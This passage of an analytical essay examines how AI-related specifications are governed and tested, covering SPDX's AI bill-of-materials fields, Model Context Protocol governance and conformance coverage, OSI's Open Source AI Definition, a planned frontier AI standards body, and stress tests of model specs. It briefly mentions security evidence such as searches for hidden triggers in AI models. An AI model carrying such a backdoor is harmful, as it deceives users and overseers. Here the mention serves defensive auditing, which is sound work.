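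At a panel in Vancouver, somebody asked whether a program could search fields such as energy consumption and metrics. These were free text, so one company could have written "about 36 megawatt-hours, mostly training" and another "36,500 kWh including tests", and no program could have compared them reliably. The group replaced the text with structured types. Energy use is now recorded as a number and a unit from a fixed list, with separate entries for training, fine-tuning and everyday use. A buyer with fifty such records could sort the models by training energy.

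The fix for metrics was weaker. Each metric is a pair of text entries, a name and a value, and developers decide how to write both. One could write "accuracy" and "0.92" where another writes "acc" and "92%", and a program would not match the two. A fixed list of names for the ten or so most common metrics would have helped, although the group would have had to agree on what each one measures.

A working group of OpenChain, a project on licence compliance in open-source software, also led the SPDX group to add a field that auditors need, for the standards a model already follows. Rajbahadur and colleagues describe the field as covering models and datasets, but in the released text it belongs only to the AI profile. The field is also free text, so an entry is only a supplier's statement that it followed a standard.

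After discussions at the Japanese summit in 2022, the group concluded that tracking a model's history separately from its data's history would make the format harder to adopt, so it merged the two into one field on how the data was collected. The merger looks incomplete because the released AI profile also has a field on training whose suggested contents include the source of the training data, so two careful developers could record the same fact in different fields.

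Members also took the draft to specialists in neighbouring fields. In December 2023 it came up at W3C's *DPVCG Meeting Call* (2023), a meeting of a group that maintains a shared vocabulary for data privacy. The four people present discussed which parts of their vocabulary mattered to SPDX and what they could send back. Such comments take little effort to collect and come from people who already know where similar definitions have caused trouble.

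### Releasing with mistakes in the text

SPDX released version 3.0 on 16 April 2024. For this release, several of the AI group's fields needed changes to the data model that all of SPDX shares, so the group had to take them to the technical team responsible for that model and agree on matching changes with the other working groups. Anyone extending an existing specification should allow time for this coordination, since the host project has its own priorities.

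The released text had obvious gaps. The clause for terms and definitions began with the words "To do: Need to fill this in". The text still described energy consumption as free-form text, although the group had already changed it to a structured type.

The field on autonomy, which takes yes, no or no assertion, had a more serious fault that remained after nearly a year of public release candidates. The April summary described the field as stating whether a human is involved in the software's decisions, so a developer would naturally have answered yes for a system with human oversight. In December SPDX defined the answers, and yes now means that the system is fully automated. Two people could have honestly given opposite answers for the same system in April, so a reader of an April record that used the field can't know which meaning its author had in mind.

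The December text corrected the description of energy use but contains an error in an example, which records 0.0042 kilowatt-hours as 0.042. Examples need as much checking as rules because many developers copy them without reading the definition.

SPDX's wording is still changing, although ISO (2026) already lists version 3.0 as a draft of a formal standard. For example, the sample entry for the *limitation* field changed from a model unsuitable for a certain demographic group's data in version 3.0.1 to poor accuracy for that group in version 3.1.

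### Members who leave and proposals that stall

Several people who had shaped the early drafts stopped coming when their employers' priorities changed. Others joined late and did important work on one phase. Work that nobody had taken over often sat unfinished, and progress slowed. Volunteers' time depends on their managers, so any project lasting three years can expect this. Other parts of SPDX have also struggled to keep going. According to SPDX's list of meetings, the software builds group has paused regular meetings until further notice.

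The AI group responded by creating a core group with rotating membership that could make decisions, so a missing volunteer no longer held up decisions. Everyone else could still contribute. The release suggests that this worked, although Rajbahadur and colleagues don't say when they set up the core group or how much work it rescued.

The public archive also lets a newcomer find out why a field exists by looking up the meeting where members argued about it. But the archive starts in April 2022, and members were already proposing fields earlier that year, so people may have to rely on memory for some of the original reasons. A group can avoid this with little effort by adding one line to each field when it enters the draft, saying who proposed it and what it is for.

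The other recurring problem was proposals to add, remove or reword a field for a vague reason or one that mattered only to a single company. For example, if a member asks for a field on "ethical considerations", the discussion can go on for weeks because members are reluctant to argue against ethics. Under the inclusion rules, the chair can ask what a developer would enter in the field and who would use it. If the proposer can answer, the idea may become a narrower field, such as whether a dataset contains sensitive personal information. If not, the proposal is left for a later version.

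Rajbahadur and colleagues report that applying the rules consistently greatly reduced friction. They give no figures, and the people who ran the process are more likely to feel that it ran smoothly than those whose proposals failed.

### How many people reviewed the text

Of the 92 people who came to the group's 82 meetings, 72 came to six or fewer. Together, those 72 accounted for an average of at most about five attendees per meeting. The average was probably much lower, because many people try a meeting once. The regular members must have done nearly all the sustained work.

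Attending a meeting is also different from reading a draft. At an hour each, 82 meetings allow less than an hour for each of the 103 candidates, even if the group discussed nothing else. Most of the careful reading probably happened outside the meetings, and nobody has published a count of who did it.

The 20 proposed edits to the AI text came from at most about 20 people. The number of outside reviewers was probably smaller, because active contributors tend to propose several edits and some of them were probably members of the group. The count leaves out readers who found nothing to change and people who commented only at conferences.

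Later meetings were small too. When Rajbahadur and colleagues presented an analysis of the finished fields to the AI and Dataset group in 2025, four people attended. SPDX's *Outreach calls minutes* for December 2024 list six people at each of two meetings held two weeks apart, and five people attended both. Interest usually falls after a release, so these figures probably understate attendance during the drafting, but they suggest that a few people do much of SPDX's work.

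A list of names in a specification is poor evidence that those people reviewed it. The acknowledgments in SPDX 3.0 list about a hundred people, but the copyright notice goes back to 2010, so the list probably covers fourteen years of work on the whole format.

The faults in the April text also suggest that either very few people read the affected pages closely or those who did lacked the time to correct them. The unfinished clause on terms was near the front, and anyone who compared the energy field's description with its type would have seen the contradiction.

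A reasonable guess is that five to ten people read every AI field carefully before the release, and perhaps fifteen more knew some of the fields well. That is respectable for a volunteer project, and a company's internal policy may get less review. But treating all "92 participants" as careful reviewers would overstate the number by a factor of around ten.

A project can spare its readers this guesswork by asking reviewers which clauses they read and publishing the answers with their names. It would then see before the release which fields nobody had read, and could ask two people to read them.

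## Who decides what goes into an open specification

Anyone can comment on an open draft, but in most projects only a few people can change it. In SPDX, for example, the working group decided which proposed edits to reject. Authors who want to add a clause to a specification therefore need to know who can approve or reject changes, and so do readers deciding how much to trust it.

### Getting a rule into the Model Context Protocol

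The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to tools, has unusually detailed rules on who decides what goes into its specification. For example, a developer might want to replace its one line on logging, under which clients SHOULD log tool use, with a rule that clients MUST write a record before every call.

Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a change like this needs a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a document that describes the change and the reasons for it. The SEP needs a sponsor, usually a working group, before formal review. The developer must therefore take the idea to the right group, win its agreement and build a working prototype. The core maintainers, who steer the whole protocol, can also sponsor a proposal but generally won't. If a proposal has no sponsor after 180 days, the project marks it dormant and closes it, though the author can revive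 it by finding a sponsor later.

Only people with the status of Member can open a request to change the Model Context Protocol specification. Anyone else can still propose a change, but has to ask a sponsor or a group's leader to file it and name them as the author. According to the project's *Contributor Ladder*, becoming a Member takes two or three months of steady contributions and the backing of either a core maintainer or two people from different organisations. When the project introduced SEPs in 2025, it told authors to start by posting an issue, but a newcomer now needs help from an insider.

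The working group decides by lazy consensus, as described in Model Context Protocol's *Working groups and interest groups*. Someone announces a proposal with a deadline of at least five days, or ten if it is significant, and silence counts as consent. Any recognised member of the group can block it with a written objection that offers an alternative or explains what would resolve the problem. The group then votes, and half of its active members must take part. In a group with 12 active members, six people could vote and four of them could decide the outcome. This is quick, but a member who is away for two weeks may miss the deadline and be counted as consenting.

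After that, the proposal goes to the core maintainers. An earlier version of Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* had them decide at a meeting every two weeks. They still meet that often, but under the newer text the sponsor opens a recorded seven-day vote, and more than half of all core maintainers must vote in favour. Model Context Protocol lists eight people who can vote, including two lead maintainers, so a proposal needs five votes. If three people are away or abstain, the other five must all vote in favour. A four–four split sends the proposal back to draft.

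The newer text fits a six-monthly release schedule that the Model Context Protocol project announced on 11 November 2026. Proposals for the release planned for 30 March 2027 must be complete by mid-January, including the final wording, a working implementation and a conformance test. A developer who started on the logging rule in December would almost certainly miss that date. Reviews for the following release, on 28 September 2027, begin in late March, so the rule would take nearly ten months at best.

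The core maintainers also choose the project's priorities, which may be a bigger obstacle for a proposal than the vote. Proposals outside those priorities wait longer and must meet a higher standard. The roadmap that Model Context Protocol (2026) updated on 16 November has five priority areas. Audit logging isn't named in any of them, though the developer could argue that it belongs under "Enterprise-Ready Security". A group's leader can also close a proposal that doesn't fit the roadmap, but must give written reasons. The author can appeal, but the appeal goes to the core maintainers, who wrote the roadmap.

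### The lead maintainers

The two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision. They also appoint and remove the other core maintainers. They hold the role for life, and contributors can't work their way up to it.

Delimarsky, Soria Parra and a third voter, Paul Carleton, all work for Anthropic, which created the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Maintainer update* (2026), which announced Delimarsky's appointment in April, gives his employer, and Nalley's *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) gives that of the other two. The others include Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services and Nick Cooper of OpenAI.

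In *Model Context Protocol Governance*, Soria Parra (2025) tied membership to individuals instead of companies, partly to stop any one organisation from capturing the project. Under this rule Anthropic has no reserved seat, and Soria Parra would keep the role after changing jobs. But the rule doesn't limit how many of the eight voters can work for the same company. The project is stricter about smaller disputes that a working group's leader escalates, where the core maintainer who resolves the dispute should not share an employer with the people involved.

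Giving one or two people the last word lets them end deadlocks and helps keep a protocol designed by several rival companies from ending up with a separate feature for each company. Lead maintainers are supposed to step in only on contested governance questions or when the core maintainers can't decide, and to explain their reasoning publicly. Still, an engineer at a competitor has to trust two Anthropic employees to use the veto fairly.

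The rules for replacing a lead maintainer also keep the choice inside the project. In *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*, Soria Parra (2025) proposed that any remaining lead maintainers appoint the successor. If none remain, the core maintainers choose a successor by majority vote within 30 days and run the project by two-thirds vote in the meantime. Soria Parra rejected an open election because it could be slow and disruptive. One of the two original lead maintainers, Justin Spahr-Summers, now has emeritus status, which carries no powers.

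Only lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules. Two-thirds of the core maintainers, currently six of the eight, must approve. The two lead maintainers can vote, so they need four more votes, from people they can remove. The comment period can be as short as five days. Soria Parra defended this by writing that five days allow for at least one meeting cycle, but the core maintainers meet every two weeks, so the whole period could pass between meetings.

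LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company, must also approve any such change, which provides one outside check. The licence provides another by allowing anyone to copy the specification and develop a rival version. In practice, few people would switch to a rival version. The project counted over 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits in December 2025, and a rival is of little use if existing clients and servers ignore it.

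### The move to the Linux Foundation

On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund co-founded by Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. The project's announcement, *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), said that "little changes" for MCP and that the new governing board would handle budgets, recruit members and approve new projects, while the maintainers kept full control of the technical work.

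The donation gave the protocol a neutral host, so Anthropic can no longer simply change the licence or shut the project down. But it did not make decisions about the text neutral, and a company uneasy about Anthropic's influence over the text had much the same reason to be uneasy afterward.

Platinum membership of the Agentic AI Foundation guarantees a seat on its governing board and costs $350,000, or $370,000 for a company that is not yet in the Linux Foundation. All eight Platinum places are taken. Gold members pay $200,000 and can nominate candidates for a shared seat. Silver members pay by size, from $5,000 for a firm with fewer than 100 employees that already belongs to the Linux Foundation. Charities, universities and public bodies can join free but have no vote. The foundation had 190 member organisations by May 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds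 43 New Members* (2026).

The day after the launch, Melvin Carvalho called this "a pay for access model" on a mailing list of the web standards body W3C. Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, replied in the same thread that W3C and the Eclipse Foundation also charge fees, mostly to pay administrators' salaries.

Fees pay for meetings, lawyers and staff that volunteers can't provide, which can speed up a project. But they also limit who gets a say. The foundation's technical committee, which reviews new projects, has one member from each Platinum company. A university with a good proposal has to convince eight large companies and can never get a vote itself. The fees don't buy votes on MCP's text, though, and someone from a five-person firm could in principle become a core maintainer without paying anything.

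### Rough consensus and counting heads

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where Sharif posted the agent logging draft, has no paid membership and tries to avoid voting. The chairs of each working group judge whether it has reached "rough consensus". At a meeting, a chair may ask people to hum for or against an idea to gauge opinion, but the hum doesn't decide anything. The chair then asks the objectors for their reasons, and for each one the group has to either change the text or explain why it can accept the problem.

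The number of supporters matters little under this method. If a hundred people like a logging format and one points out that anyone could forge the records, the group has to answer the objection. A company gains nothing from sending thirty employees to hum, at least if the chair is doing the job properly. People who think the chair has misjudged can appeal through several levels, and most members of the committee that picks the IETF's senior leaders are volunteers chosen by lot.

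Rough consensus can be slow, since one stubborn and articulate person can keep a discussion going for months. It also favours people whose employers pay them to keep arguing, and a chair may mistake exhaustion for agreement. MCP uses rough consensus only in its interest groups, which discuss problems and reach non-binding conclusions.

Counting votes is faster, and anyone can check the result. But the project must keep a fixed list of voters and say in advance what the vote will decide. MCP does both. Both are much harder in an open process with volunteers from all over the world.

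### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, has maintained the best-known definition of open-source software since 1998. In October 2024 it published the Open Source AI Definition, which sets out what a developer must release before calling an AI system open source. Most of the dispute over the definition was about training data. The definition requires developers to release the model's code and parameters, but they can withhold the data if they provide information detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

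OSI argued that developers often can't lawfully publish their data. A hospital, for example, can't release the patient records used to train a diagnostic model. Critics, including Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, thought OSI was eroding the meaning of "open source", because people who can't see the data can't fully study or rebuild the system.

The critics also objected to the process, which OSI called co-design. It included public drafts, an online forum, workshops in several countries and working groups of volunteers. Each working group took one AI system, such as Llama 2 or BLOOM, and voted on which of its parts people need in order to use, study, modify and share it. The votes did not clearly make training data a requirement. Critics disputed how the organisers had counted the votes, and whether a few dozen volunteers should settle the question by voting at all. OSI's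 board made the final decision and approved the text.

Far more people could take part in OSI's vote than in an MCP vote, yet it caused more resentment, probably because the volunteers had reason to think they were deciding the outcome. People who propose changes to MCP don't expect to decide the outcome. OSI could have avoided some of the quarrel by announcing before the vote who was eligible, how it would combine the results, and whether they would bind the board.

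The dispute then extended to OSI's board elections. In early 2025 Kuhn and the lawyer Richard Fontana ran for the board on a reform platform that included reconsidering the definition. OSI left both out of the results because they had not signed its board agreement in the form it required. The elections were advisory, since the existing board makes the appointments. Excluding two leading critics over paperwork was bound to look bad, though OSI may have had sound legal reasons for insisting on the agreement.

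Meanwhile, the Free Software Foundation, which has its own definition of free software, began writing separate criteria for machine learning and took the stricter view on training data. The EU AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain duties, but under its own conditions rather than OSI's definition. Developers, campaigners and regulators therefore still use "open source" to mean different things.

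### The standards body planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google, its closest competitors at the top of the AI market, to set safety standards, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. In July he called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States.

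The companies at first wanted federal oversight, Stan (2026) reported on 28 September in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The Information, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three were going ahead without the government and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The planned body is reportedly called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

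The comparison with FINRA is weak without government backing. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA by law, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it and approves its rules. The planned body would have neither mandatory membership nor a federal supervisor, at least at first. It would be more like a club whose members agree to test their products the same way.

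Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan a cartel. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September, Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few dominant companies writing them and deciding how fast the technology develops. Part of his complaint is about competition law. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the US government to loosen antitrust rules so that AI companies could cooperate on safety, according to Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*. When rivals agree to hold back their products, it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether they are protecting the public or their prices.

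Gomez's main precedent is credit rating. In 1975 the SEC recognised three firms whose bond ratings it would rely on, and it never published criteria for others to qualify. The companies whose bonds these firms rated paid their fees. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, Gomez wrote, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis. Gomez leaves out that the SEC recognised several more firms in between and that mergers brought the number back down, but the outcome was much the same.

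The part about fees applies directly. Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the new body's funding, so the companies would be paying the people who test their models. The part about exclusion is less certain. The rating firms were powerful because a regulator's rules relied on them, and no regulator relies on the planned body. If governments, insurers or large customers began to ask for its approval, a company like Cohere could end up following tests that its competitors had written. Cohere competes with all three, so Gomez has a commercial reason to warn about this, but the risk is real.

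The case for the body is partly practical. Testing the strongest models takes rare experts and a great deal of computing power, which, as Hassabis argued, means substantial funding. Few organisations outside the industry have that much money. Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that companies need to coordinate to "make sure we have enough time to do this safely", as CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported. A company that delays a release on its own loses customers to the others, and a shared rule removes that penalty. Three companies can probably agree faster than a committee of several dozen people. Critics such as the US senator Bernie Sanders want binding international rules instead, but those would take years to negotiate.

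Some secrecy would also be justified. Unlike an open project, a body that checks whether a model will help someone make a pathogen can't publish its test questions. But that only justifies withholding the content of dangerous tests. The companies could publish the rules on who may join, what members pay, who votes, and what result counts as a failure on the first day. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that companies outnumbered everyone else on the European AI committee. In the planned body, the companies may be the only members unless the founders reserve votes for smaller developers and independent researchers.

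## Testing whether a specification is clear, complete and useful

A specification that a working group has agreed on can still be impossible to implement, or so vague that two developers build different things from it. People say they have "tested" a specification when they have answered any one of four questions: whether someone can build what it describes, whether separate implementations behave the same way, whether it covers everything it should, and whether systems that follow it cause less harm.

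A specification can be clear without being complete or useful. Suppose a rule requires a client to write a log record before every tool call. A developer can build that in an afternoon, and two developers will probably build it the same way if the rule specifies the format. But the rule may leave out the fact an investigator most needs, such as who approved a payment, and even a complete log prevents nothing if nobody reads it.

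### Can someone build it?

Under the Model Context Protocol's rules, the core maintainers can't accept a proposal without a working prototype. The prototype can be a branch of an official software kit, a small standalone program, a set of integration tests, or a sample client or server. Reviewers must be able to run it from the included instructions. It doesn't need to be production-ready, but pseudocode or a design document is not enough.

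A prototype is an easy way to find rules that sound fine but don't work. Someone prototyping "if the client cannot write the record, it MUST NOT send the call" would soon have to decide what the client does when the disk fills up halfway through a batch of ten calls, which the rule doesn't cover.

### Why one implementation is not enough

Whoever writes a rule often writes the prototype too. Because they already know what the rule means, they will read ambiguous wording the intended way without noticing. In April 2024, for example, SPDX's autonomy field had two opposite readings. A program that stores a yes or a no works under both, so building one would not have exposed the ambiguity.

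Model Context Protocol gives a similar reason for asking for more than a reference implementation. Such an implementation shows one valid reading of the text, so a TypeScript version is little help to someone checking whether their own Rust code is right.

The project therefore also requires somebody to write a conformance scenario between acceptance and final status. This is a scripted exchange in which a program sends messages to a client or server and checks the responses. The proposal's reference implementation must pass the scenario. The requirement applies only after acceptance so that nobody has to write tests for proposals that the maintainers then reject, but the project encourages authors to draft the scenario earlier because writing a test shows where a MUST is unclear.

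The scenario comes with a traceability file that has a row for every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal. Each row names either the check that tests the statement or the reason for leaving it out. The project accepts two kinds of reason. Either the test program can't check the behaviour yet, in which case the row should link to an open issue, or an outside tester can't observe the behaviour, such as how a client displays a result. MAY statements need no row, and a failed SHOULD produces only a warning.

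If a test and the specification disagree, the specification takes precedence and the project treats the test as a bug, because otherwise the tests would become a second specification that nobody had voted on. An implementer who thinks a test is wrong can open an issue that cites the specification's text. Once a maintainer labels the test disputed, it doesn't count against anyone until the dispute is settled.

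The sponsor, who usually acts for the working group that wants the proposal to pass, checks that the file is complete and decides what counts as a requirement. The maintainers of the test repository review the code, but they don't judge whether the tests cover enough.

The requirement also applies only to new proposals. Older parts of the protocol get tests when volunteers write them, and the protocol has changed quickly. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) lists five substantive versions from October 2024 to June 2025.

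### Ten MUSTs and eight exclusions

Suppose a working group turns the logging idea into a proposal with ten MUSTs. Two concern messages. The client MUST put a record number in every tool call, and the server MUST send the same number back. The other eight concern the log itself, such as writing the record before the call, giving the time in UTC and keeping records for six months. The test program can check the record numbers but has no access to the log, so the file lists two checks and eight exclusions, with an acceptable reason for each exclusion.

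A company then tests its client, which scores 100% by passing the one check that applies to it. A client that keeps no log and just counts upwards from one would get the same score as a client that follows every logging rule. A company that makes both a client and a server, and passes both checks, has still shown only that it follows two of the ten rules.

Model Context Protocol uses the same numbers, ten MUSTs and eight exclusions, as an example of a file that a sponsor should re-examine, because either the rules are hard to test or the test author stopped early. Oddly, a proposal with only the eight logging rules would need no scenario, because the project exempts proposals whose requirements all concern behaviour that testers can't observe.

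Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sorts software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code developers use to build clients and servers, into three tiers. The top tier requires a 100% pass rate and the second 80%. Both rates exclude tests that are pending, skipped or disputed, and tests for experimental features. A second-tier kit can fail one test in five, and because all tests count equally, the percentage doesn't show whether the failed tests were about security or the wording of an error message.

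"100% compliant" therefore means that the software passed every required test that applied to it, not counting tests that were disputed or unwritten when the project fixed the test list. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the tiers suggested badges such as "90% MCP Compliant". A buyer who sees such a badge should ask how many of the rules have a test.

### What perfect scores can hide

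About half the requirements in recent proposals have a test. *Conformance Coverage*, a report by the developer of the third-party toolkit mcpkit, draws on the project's own traceability data and covers twelve proposals with 159 requirements in total. Of these, 79 have a test, 78 have an exclusion and two have neither.

Some of the exclusions are harmless. Eighteen are for rules that a later proposal made unnecessary or moved out of the core protocol. If those rules are not counted, the tests cover 56% of the requirements. Another six exist because there is no way yet to test clients that talk to a server on the same machine.

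Other excluded rules would matter to a cautious buyer. Clients MUST keep refresh tokens confidential; these tokens let them renew their access to an account. Caches MUST NOT share stored results between authorisations, because that could show one user's data to another. Servers MUST apply appropriate access controls. Excluding these rules is reasonable, because a tester who only exchanges messages can't inspect a program's storage. But somebody else then has to check them, and the score doesn't show whether anyone has.

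In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the official Python and TypeScript kits with the protocol's schema, a machine-readable list of fields and their permitted values, and with 485 rules from the specification's text. They confirmed 13 gaps in the Python kit and 19 in the TypeScript kit, and the kits' developers reproduced them. Each kit had passed all 42 applicable checks in the project's test suite.

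For example, one field must hold a number from 0 to 1, but the Python kit accepted 1001. The official suite missed such gaps because its scenarios mostly send correct messages and rarely test how a kit handles incorrect ones.

The two kits also differ on 17 rules about the form of a message, which one kit enforces and the other doesn't. The Python kit is stricter on 11 of them, mostly about web addresses, and the TypeScript kit is stricter on 6. Both kits come from the same project and score 100%, so kits from independent builders with less contact would probably differ more.

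The true number of gaps is probably higher than 13 and 19, because the researchers found no relevant code to examine for roughly 30% of the written rules. They used a language model to look for code that broke the rules, but it was unreliable on its own. Only five of the 39 suspected problems it flagged survived closer checking.

A specification can also be tested before anyone builds anything from it. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes translating a protocol's clauses into a formal model, which a computer can search for violations of security principles. A violation found at this stage is a fault in the specification, so careful programming that follows the text won't remove it. The second phase replays the sequences from the model search against live software.

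### Does it cover what it must?

Measuring coverage requires choosing a list of things the specification should cover, and that choice largely determines the score. Rajbahadur and colleagues checked the SPDX format for AI bills of materials against four such lists.

| What they compared the format with | Result | Who did the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Registration rules in the EU AI Act, EU and US medical device rules, and the IEEE 7000 ethics standards | 13 of 14 AI Act items, all the medical device items, and over 40 IEEE subclauses (more than 90%) | Two of the paper's authors, then two others |
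| Requirements from eight studies of compliance, open-source risk and supply chains | 46 of 46 | One author, then another, with comments from 16 people at two meetings |
| Interviews with ten practitioners | 24 of 26 topics | Two authors |
| One multinational software company's checklists, model cards and third-party models | Every checklist field, 60% of model-card fields, and 40% of the fields for third-party models filled automatically | A team at the company |

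The first result covers only part of the AI Act. The researchers took its fourteen items from Articles 49 and 60, which they used for the information a provider must register before deploying or testing a high-risk system. The list didn't include the Act's rules on logging and human oversight. The item missing from the format is the parties involved in testing. A supplier can record their contact details but has no explicit way to state their role.

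The score also depends on what counts as covering an item. Several medical device items count as covered because the rules ask for a summary or a description, and SPDX has free-text fields, such as *comment*, that can hold one. By the same measure, a format with only one free-text field would score 14 out of 14. Rajbahadur and colleagues acknowledge that relying on free text may limit automation.

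The two authors who matched the laws to the format, and the two who reviewed their work, also wrote the white paper that explains the format. Their knowledge makes crude errors unlikely, but they know what they intended each field to hold, which an auditor who has only the text doesn't know.

The 46 of 46 result deserves more suspicion. The researchers started from six uses for AI bills of materials, published in June 2025 by a group that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had convened. They merged the six into three themes, chose eight studies on those themes, and extracted requirements from the studies. By then the format was over a year old and the team knew it well. Rajbahadur was also an author of at least one of the eight studies. The 16 people who heard the results, 12 from the CISA group and four from SPDX's own group, were broadly positive but said a line-by-line review would take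 more time.

A team with a different list got a very different score. In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory started from known attacks on AI models and asked what evidence a security team would need, such as the results of a search for hidden triggers. Nine of the 26 fields in their comparison have a counterpart in SPDX.

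They are promoting their own framework, and their table looks too harsh in places. SPDX can list the files in a package and record a hash for each, but the table shows no counterpart for either. Counting both would bring SPDX to 11 of 26, still far from 46 of 46.

The interviews with practitioners were better designed in one respect. The interviewers didn't show the ten participants the proposed fields, so they had to say in their own words what they wanted to know about an AI system. One lead data scientist wanted to know the licence, the training data, the demographics it covered, the known biases and the accuracy. SPDX has a place for all of these, though suppliers can leave most of them blank.

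But the authors found the ten people through their professional networks. Four reported no experience with bills of materials and three reported none with developing AI, so only three had worked with both. The interviews took place between 2022 and mid-2023, while the group was still revising the fields, so some of the agreement may exist because the group acted on what the interviewees said. That is a good way to write a specification, but it makes the interviews a weaker test.

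Outsiders carried out only one of the four studies, the company study, which ran from June to September 2024. Rajbahadur and colleagues don't name the company or say how many fields its ethics and legal checklists contain, so "every field" could mean ten or two hundred. The 40% for third-party models is less encouraging than it sounds, because staff would have to find the other 60% some other way.

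All four exercises tested whether the format has a place for a given fact. None of them had two people separately document the same AI system and compare their records. That would have tested the wording, and it might have revealed that the autonomy field was unclear. SPDX didn't settle the field's meaning until December 2024.

### Documents about how a model should behave

AI companies also publish model specifications, which describe how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). These are much harder to test than protocols, because a program can check whether a number lies between 0 and 1 but not whether an answer follows principles such as "assume best intentions".

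*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a method roughly equivalent to comparing independent builds. If several models that a company trained on the same document handle a request in very different ways, the document may be unclear on that point.

The researchers started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models express in real conversations, such as diplomatic cooperation. They drew 150,000 random pairs and, for each pair, had AI models write a request in which the two values conflict. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Because neutral requests were often too easy, they added versions that lean towards one value or the other. This gave them over 410,000 scenarios, from which they kept a more varied set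 of 300,000.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and an AI model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The answers differed widely across most of the models in more than 70,000 scenarios.

To test whether disagreement between models had anything to do with their specifications, the researchers used OpenAI's spec, the only detailed one they found in public at the time. Three AI judges checked the answers of five OpenAI models against it. The judges found a problem with all five answers in 1.1% of a random sample of scenarios, and in 5.1% of the scenarios where the models disagreed strongly. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them.

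The researchers read some of these cases and found contradictions. One kind involved information that could help either a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm. Refusing would fail to assume best intentions, and helping would break a safety rule. In another case, a user in a dangerous area asked how to make weapons for self-defence. All the models refused to explain how to build a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed them all, because the spec gave no basis for preferring the more helpful refusals.

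The judges often disagreed with each other as well. On average, two of them reached the same verdict 72% of the time, but much of that would happen by chance. They flagged about 40% of answers, so two judges guessing at that rate would agree on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of cases. Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the judges close:

κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 0.42 is moderate, since 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. OpenAI's o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out well-established science made it inaccurate. OpenAI could settle whether such omissions count as inaccuracy by adding one sentence or example to the spec.

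Zhang and colleagues concluded that most such disputes came from different readings of the text. That is plausible, but the judges may also be unreliable. A panel of people judging the same cases would help to separate the two explanations. Three of the five researchers came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and they were testing a competitor's document. The Claude judge flagged 48% of answers, compared with about 36% for the other two judges. The scenarios were built around conflicts, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users run into a contradiction. All twelve models are now out of date, and the method is more useful than the specific results.

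Independent advice on writing model specs is very recent. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) published *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* on 9 November and noted how little existed before. They offer a way to classify model specs and guidance on writing and implementing them. They also describe eight open problems, so a company that follows the guidance will still have to make some decisions without much help.

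Even a clear spec is only useful if the model follows it. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* lists how to evaluate adherence among the questions that still need work, and notes that a company may not follow its own process for making a model adhere to its spec. The judges' moderate agreement is part of the difficulty, because if careful readers can't agree on what the spec requires, a company can't confidently say what share of answers comply.

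### Does following it make systems safer?

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether adopting an AI specification reduced harm. One may exist that is hard to find, but the published tests of MCP, SPDX and OpenAI's spec weren't designed to measure this.

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) borrows a useful chain of terms from safety engineering. An attribute is something people can observe about a system, and a criterion is the limit the attribute must stay within. Crossing the limit can signal a hazardous state, which can lead to harm. For the logging rule, the attribute is the share of tool calls with a record, and the criterion is 100%. If the share drops to 90%, a tenth of the agent's payments are untraceable, which is a hazard. Harm follows only if one of those payments is wrong and the company can't correct it.

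A conformance test only checks whether the criterion is met. Finding out whether the rule reduces accidents means comparing companies that adopted it with companies that didn't. Companies that choose a strict log are probably more careful in other ways too, so they might have had fewer accidents even without it. A researcher could compare the same company before and after it adopted the rule, but its models, software and staff will have changed as well.

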